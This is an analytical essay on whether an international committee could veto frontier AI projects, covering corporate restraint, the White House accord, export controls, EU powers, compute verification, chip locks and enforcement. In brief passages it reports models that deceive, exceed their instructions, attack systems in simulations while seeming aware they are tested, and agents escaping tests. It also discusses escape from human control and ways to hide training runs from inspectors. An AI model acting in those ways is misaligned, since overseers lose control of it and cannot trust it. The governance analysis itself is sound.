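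It is hard to say whether the committee has ever blocked anything. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) reports that the model did badly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive people and exceed its instructions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision to the press. Neither Jackson's article nor NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) mentions the committee, which might have ordered the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards.

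The decision did OpenAI modest harm. Some users said they would switch to Anthropic, and the company had to disappoint developers the day before its annual conference. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By then it had also ended a brief pause in training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI chose the reason for this refusal and could end it at any time, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would treat a refusal imposed by someone else.

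Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. (The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so the results may not carry over to real systems.)

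In OpenAI's defence, its staff knew GPT-6.1 better than any regulator could have, and they held it back before customers had used it. A government could use that knowledge by making safety staff report their results to a regulator, which would then decide. Jackson's best point is that OpenAI can't hold back Google's or Meta's models, however honest it is about its own.

### The White House accord

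The US government has chosen to rely mainly on this kind of self-restraint. On 29 September Donald Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the government's new term for AI in general. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, and fits on one page. Each company promised four layers of control:

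- internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

These controls cover training as well as release, so they go beyond the known powers of OpenAI's committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a single way of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and presumably replace one that is too strict.

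The accord also gives nobody outside a company the right to stop a project, judging by the long passages of it in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor who found a dangerous model would report it to the board committee. If the directors did nothing, the auditor could do nothing more under the accord. Neither Chinese companies nor other governments are parties to it.

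The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress let a regulator choose the auditors and required companies to stop when an auditor objected, the accord would become a national veto. The government has shown some signs of moving towards regulation. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. But a developer that reports an incident can still continue the project.

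### Washington's order to Anthropic

The US government had treated Anthropic much less gently that June. Days after the company released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to order it to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

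Anthropic announced the order on 12 June and disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, instead of trying to sort people by nationality. The order apparently concerned a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considered this a narrow problem and said it had received no detailed written evidence. It complied even though it called the order a misunderstanding, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also called it disproportionate. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them.

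This is strong evidence that a leading developer will obey its host government, even when the developer disagrees and its newest products are at stake. Anthropic had little choice, since breaking American export controls can be a crime. A veto committee might therefore not need its own means of enforcement if host governments turned its refusals into orders like this one.

It is uncertain whether governments would enforce a committee's veto. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the US order to Anthropic the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models, but the order's purpose was to keep an American model away from foreigners. A veto committee would often need Washington to hold back an American firm for the sake of foreigners, which is much harder to justify to American voters. The order also didn't forbid Anthropic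 from training new models.

China has at least as much power over its firms. Since 2023 it has required developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before release. These developers therefore already need permission, though the rule mostly concerns political content. Chinese regulators have also shown that they will impose large losses. In November 2020 they stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $34 billion of shares, two days before trading was due to start. In both countries, firms would probably obey a committee's refusal once their own government had adopted it.

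### Britain's lost and restored access

A host government can also weaken a committee without openly defying it, by controlling what outsiders can test. Britain's AI Security Institute has usually tested the most advanced American models before release, but only with the developers' consent. It has no legal power to demand a model or to block one.

In September that consent became unreliable. Anthropic didn't let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, and told it that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official defended the request as the policy for "every new frontier model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. But the institute had tested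 GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy was either new or loosely applied.

The Trump administration dropped the request in October after British lobbying. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said he was very confident that Britain could now test the latest models. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

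A committee that lost its access in this way could keep voting but miss many more dangerous projects. Suppose the members in the nine-member example recognised only 40% of dangerous projects because they had to rely on the developer's report. Under the three-vote rule, the committee would then miss 23% of dangerous projects instead of 0.4%. The host government would have allowed these projects without disobeying a single refusal. The founders could prevent this by treating any model the committee can't test as refused.

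### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union claims the strongest right to block models that firms build elsewhere. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's main powers.

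| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Known use by 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 developers in August, and later ones to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 92 | Test a model and demand access to it | None, though the EU's cybersecurity agency has tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra |
| 93 | Order safety measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | None |
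| 101 | Fine the developer | None |

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. The Commission can also fine developers that give misleading answers or refuse access to a model. Before it orders a withdrawal, it would normally hold talks with the developer, and it can make any commitments the developer offers binding.

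On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases". On 6 November, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the summer's incidents, in which American AI agents had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that she still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. She said investigations were a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

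The Commission may also lack power over the incidents it is asking about. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to lawyers, the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. The law is also a stop rule, since developers can release a model in Europe without the Commission's approval.

An Italian case suggests that OpenAI would obey a withdrawal order within Europe. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI promptly made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, and restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and an age check. The service stayed up in other countries throughout. DeepSeek was less cooperative in January 2025, when it told the same regulator that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it.

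### How much pressure other states could apply

A withdrawal from Europe alone wouldn't stop a project. To do that, other states would have to make it unprofitable.

Suppose a firm earns *R* a year, of which a share *s* comes from countries that have refused its new model. The model would add *G* if the firm could sell it everywhere. If those countries bar only the new model, the firm earns *R* + (1 − *s*)*G* by releasing it elsewhere, which is always more than *R*. If they bar all its products, the firm earns (1 − *s*)(*R* + *G*), so it does better to obey when

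*G*/*R* < *s*/(1 − *s*).

Countries that provide a quarter of the firm's revenue could therefore deter it from releasing a model that would raise revenue by less than a third. If the firm expected a superintelligence to multiply its revenue by ten, countries providing more than 90% of its current revenue would have to refuse the superintelligence to deter its release. They would also have to give up the firm's existing products, which their businesses might not tolerate for long.

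The host government might retaliate as well. In December 2025 the EU fined Musk's social network X €120 million under its law on online platforms. Later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the country. Forcing an American company to withdraw a frontier model would cost the company far more than that fine, and would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

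The countries that supply advanced chips and the equipment to make them can apply more direct pressure. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and two South Korean firms make most of the fast memory the chips need. Without these suppliers, American developers could keep using the chips they have but would struggle to add more.

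But the suppliers depend on the United States too. ASML's machines use light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego, and Washington could block their export. Taiwan could do the most damage by stopping deliveries, but it relies on American weapons to deter China. The *Pax Silica Declaration*, the founding text of the American-led initiative that the EU has joined, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". A signatory that withheld machines to enforce a committee's refusal would disrupt the supply chain that the others had joined to protect. The suppliers already withhold their most advanced machines from China, so they have little left to threaten it with, and cutting off only the United States might give China the lead.

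China has shown that restricting supplies the United States urgently needs can win concessions from Washington. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and some chipmaking equipment. Three weeks later the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. That rule was only a month old, though, and giving it up was much easier than giving up a lead in AI would be.

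### What would show real obedience

The best evidence that a firm would obey, as with a great power, would be that it had obeyed an outside body's refusal against its own interests. Suppose the European Commission ordered OpenAI to withdraw a new flagship model from Europe, and OpenAI disputed the order in court but suspended the model worldwide until the judges ruled, even as it lost customers to Google. That would be good evidence that OpenAI would obey a committee. If Washington let the suspension stand without threatening tariffs, that would be some evidence that the US government would too.

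Governments don't have to wait for such a case. The United States could promise Britain that no American developer would release a frontier model until Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it, and that an objection would delay the release by 30 days. If a model were worth $10 billion a year, each delay would cost about $820 million. That loss would be serious but not unthinkable, since Anthropic lost the use of its two newest models for almost three weeks in June on the US government's orders. If Washington wouldn't accept a delay at the request of a close ally, it would hardly accept a refusal from a committee that included China. Beijing could make a similar promise, such as having DeepSeek withhold a model's weights for 30 days if foreign testers objected.

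The timing of the objection would matter too, because a company could easily accept a month's delay while no competitor had anything new to sell. If OpenAI accepted one just before a share sale, or while DeepSeek was releasing a better model, and the US government didn't intervene, that would be much stronger evidence that both the company and the government would obey a committee.

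## Could a refusal be verified and enforced?

If the United States and China both promised to obey a committee, each would still want proof that the other was keeping its promise. The MIRI agreement sets out in detail how they could get it.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP on 2,000 chips, each as fast as an Nvidia H100, which would take about three days. The run is under the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but any run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer reports the run in advance, submits its training code and an estimate of the computation, and lets inspectors see its data under supervision. The American inspector finds a training method that isn't on the agreement's list of approved techniques and refuses to sign. The developer can give up, run the job secretly on the same chips, or move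 it elsewhere.

### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors can check on the developer only if they know where its chips are. Under the MIRI agreement, governments would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared site. A register would list each cluster's location, its connections, and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips, and the agreement's technical body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. Companies could still own their chips and use them for permitted work.

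New chips would be fairly easy to track, because two or three factories probably make most of them. Governments would have to trace older chips through sales records, electricity use and interviews with technicians. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and the buyers of those chips have good reasons to stay off a register.

Inspectors would also need to know that a declared site had no undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the building's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants.

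### What the chips are computing

The surest way to stop the refused run is to switch off the 2,000 chips and have an inspector confirm that they stay off. The MIRI agreement requires this whenever other checks can't give enough assurance. But the developer may also be using those chips to run an older model for its customers, which the agreement allows. Inspectors would then have to tell whether the chips are only running a model or also training one.

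With current methods, chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run it. Inspectors could therefore connect the chips with slower cables, which would leave enough capacity to serve customers but make large training runs impractical. They could also measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the developer's declared jobs to see whether the results match.

The refused run would take up about 3% of the chips' working time over 90 days. If the developer disguised it as ordinary jobs of equal size, and inspectors reran 50 jobs at random, they would have a 78% chance of picking at least one disguised job. With 100 reruns, the chance would be 95%.

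| Check | Could inspectors use it today? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and sales records | Yes, if owners and sellers cooperate | An international register, and a way to find smuggled chips |
| Visits and cameras | Yes | Governments' permission, especially at military sites |
| Confirming that chips are off | Yes | A way to keep permitted work going |
| Slower connections | Probably | Evidence that they would still prevent training as methods change |
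| Rerunning declared jobs | Partly | A way to do it at scale without exposing secrets |
| Checks built into the chips | Not reliably against a government | Hardware that resists a skilled attacker |

Any check on what chips compute can expose a company's secrets or a military's plans. The MIRI agreement would therefore let sensitive sites rely more on automatic checks and less on foreign visitors, but the automatic checks need the most research. In May 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team was still surveying ways to stop data centres from leaking information through unintended signals and other side channels.

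### Could the developer hide another site?

Supporters of verification reply to sceptics that a large data centre is hard to hide. It needs a lot of electricity, gives off heat that satellites can see, and employs many people. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but are much less confident about smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The table combines this figure with Scher and colleagues' estimates.

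| H100s at the hidden site | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | Yes, almost certainly |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 4 months | With difficulty |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | With great difficulty |

The supporters' reply is convincing for the largest runs. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 chips almost ten years, so anyone who wanted to finish sooner would need a larger site, which others could probably find. The reply is much less convincing for the refused run, which 1,000 hidden chips could finish in six days. The MIRI agreement's low ceiling makes it cautious but also harder to enforce, because smaller runs are easier to hide.

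Even a large site might escape notice if a government helped. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce more than 100 megawatts, so a state could power 100,000 chips without using the public grid. A 13-megawatt site could also pass for an ordinary data centre, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. Computing per watt is growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for three years, 32 megawatts would do the work that takes 130 today.

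The developer might also split the run among many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says this would weaken inspections, but that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still expose it. If 200 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. The MIRI agreement would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, which should raise these odds, but a government could choose staff who were unlikely to talk.

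Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions can push AI work into places where nobody supervises it. He focuses mainly on limits on access to models, but his evidence includes chip smuggling. In 2025 American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At Scher and colleagues' price for an H100, that is around 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. Smugglers can therefore move enough chips to matter, and although investigators sometimes catch them, they did not catch this network in time to prevent such a run.

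Sceptics also object that enforcement would be too slow. Under the MIRI agreement, an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If Washington and Beijing then agree on an inspection, the site must admit inspectors within 24 hours. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could complete several training runs at the compute ceiling in that time. Inspectors might find the chips, but the developer could already have copied the finished model to another country.

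### Locks inside the chips

A lock built into AI chips could stop a forbidden run before it began. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed one in January 2025 so that the world could sharply cut its available computing power for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would contain a secure component that let them keep running only if three international bodies signed a permission each week. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could authorise some machines and leave others locked.

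If a chip with this lock was running and nobody had broken the lock, all three bodies must have signed that week, but that wouldn't show what the chip was computing. The committee also couldn't use the lock against one Chinese developer without stopping industrial AI chips everywhere, including those that hospitals rely on. The lock would therefore suit a worldwide emergency much better than the refusal of a single project.

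Each of the three bodies could veto the operation of the world's AI chips simply by not signing. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a technical fault or a political dispute, the chips would have a 79% chance of stopping at least once in a given year. If any two of the three signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 1.5%.

Coercion makes it harder to choose how many of the three bodies must sign to keep the chips running. If all three must sign, a government that took control of one body could stop every chip, but it would need to control all three to force them to keep the chips running. If only two must sign, it would need to control two bodies to do either.

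Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would allow finer control. Each AI chip would have a secure device that checks whether its work follows agreed rules. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), these devices could help verify that nobody had trained a model above a certain size in data centres equipped with them, or that a model had passed particular safety tests. Governments could also check whether every published model came from a reported training run. But the devices would reveal nothing about data centres without them, where governments might continue racing in secret.

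Somebody would have to hold the keys for changing the chips' rules, for instance to lower the committee's ceiling. If the United States held them alone, China would have to trust its rival not to disable Chinese chips. If both countries had to sign, either could keep an outdated ceiling in place by refusing. The designers would also have to decide what happens if a key-holder disappears. If the chips kept following the old rules, there would be no sudden shutdown, but the ceiling would go out of date. If they stopped working, anyone who could destroy a key could shut them all down.

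Scher and colleagues mention cruder measures that could discourage a country from leaving the agreement they propose. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, a bilateral version of the shared off switches in MacAskill's plan. Alternatively, chips could need regular licences from several countries, which would stop renewing them if one country left.

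None of these locks is ready to enforce a treaty between hostile governments. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop hardware that could resist a skilled state working in secret, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. Less secure versions might take months. They think engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years, but only if governments already knew where the chips were. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who propose building limits on computation into chips, acknowledge that some of their mechanisms are not ready to deploy.

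### Who would punish a breach?

If a Chinese developer defied a refusal, the Chinese government would be the first to deal with it. Both the MIRI agreement and the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require governments to punish people who do banned research. Other countries would have to act if the Chinese government declined to punish the developer or was itself behind the project.

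| Penalty | Who would apply it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of chips | Exporting countries stop sales; the treaty's council can require the country to surrender hardware | It leaves hidden chips running |
| Loss of trade and market access | Countries that buy the offender's products | The buyers suffer too |
| Asset freezes, visa bans and other sanctions | Individual governments or the UN Security Council | China or the United States can veto UN sanctions |
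| Sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Any member of the treaty with credible evidence | They could start a war |

Under the MIRI agreement, the council could find a violation only by consensus, so China could block a finding against itself. Under the book's draft, a majority would be enough. A member of the MIRI agreement that attacks without waiting for the council is supposed to state publicly what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate if the attack meets the conditions, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed might not keep that promise.

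A penalty has to be large because a cheat can keep the model after inspectors discover the site. Suppose a model is worth *G* to a developer, inspectors have a probability *d* of discovering the breach, and the penalty is *P*. Cheating doesn't pay if

*dP* > *G*.

To deter cheating on a model worth $10 billion, the penalty would have to exceed $11 billion if inspectors caught 90% of cheats, and $50 billion if they caught only 20%. Few companies could pay that much, and no fine would deter a government that expected the model to give it military dominance. Better detection would therefore deter more cheating than harsher penalties would, and it is also less likely to start a war.

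### A ceiling that has to keep falling

Even with perfect inspections, the committee would have to keep lowering the ceiling. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to

10²⁴ / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years to keep blocking the same capability.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Ceiling needed after three years | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
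| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |
| 10-fold | 10²¹ | 18 hours |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 hours |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes |

The agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored partly because a cluster that size would need two years to reach the original ceiling. After three years of threefold gains each year, it would reach the same capability in less than a month. To restore the two-year delay, inspectors would have to monitor anything faster than 0.6 of an H100, including individual chips. Scher and colleagues accept that home computers would eventually become dangerous if this continued, but they don't think anybody should monitor them.

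Nobody knows the true rate of improvement. The usual estimate of threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who used data from 2012 to 2023 and looked mainly at pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes later stages of training, and gives an estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the post argued that this overstates progress in algorithms, but thought a 16-fold to 26-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score was roughly right.

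Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of several-fold to perhaps tenfold or more, and notes that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data. If so, a ban on research into algorithms would also have to cover work on data, as the ban in the MIRI agreement would.

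If the ceiling on training computation automatically fell threefold a year but training became ten times more efficient each year, after three years the ceiling would allow models that would have needed about 37 times the original limit when the treaty began. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, made training about seven times more efficient.

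### How long would blocking one project help?

A falling ceiling applies to everybody, but a committee that judged projects one at a time could refuse one developer while its competitors caught up. The best evidence on how fast they might catch up comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Since January 2026, the top open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the top closed models on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

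The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the best open model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models* finds that the general gap may be almost twice what public tests show, or nearly eight months. But outside companies that run open models for testers sometimes run them badly, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

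So if the committee refused a model that was due out in January, people might be able to download an equally capable one in May, or in September on the longest of these estimates. A competitor might match it sooner with a closed model. However, developers who trail the leader could slow down if they could no longer learn from it, for example by training on its models' answers.

A few months' delay could be very useful if the danger was that criminals would use the model to attack software, because engineers could fix many of the flaws first. It would help much less against a system that could escape human control. To prevent such an escape, the committee would have to refuse every project that reached the same level of capability, including the open ones, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

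### Tests that would settle the question

Governments could find out how well inspections work by trying to defeat them. Teams in several countries could hide clusters of 1,000 chips, some underground and some in ordinary offices, while inspectors searched with the powers a treaty would give them. If the inspectors found all 30 hidden clusters in a test, their true failure rate would probably be below 10%. The teams should also set up innocent sites that look suspicious, to measure how often inspectors raise false alarms.

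A data centre could volunteer for a similar test of what its chips were computing. Its operators would secretly train models on some days and only run them on others, and inspectors would have to identify the training days without seeing any customer's data. Another drill could measure how long inspectors take to arrive after a whistleblower's report. If they took more than 12 days, a site with 1,000 chips could finish a training run at the ceiling before they arrived.

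Chip locks need to be tested by an attacker with the resources of a government. The United States and China could each give the other's engineers a few hundred locked chips and a year to break them. They could then run a small cluster that needs a new signature every week, and deliberately withhold one to check that the cluster stops. To measure how quickly training becomes more efficient, several teams could try each year to match the same older model with as little computation as possible. They would have to keep their methods secret, since publishing them would speed up the efficiency gains that erode limits on computation.

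The hidden-cluster test matters most for choosing the compute limit. If inspectors missed half of the 1,000-chip clusters but found nearly all of those with 10,000 chips, they couldn't enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP against a determined government. They might still be able to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach it.
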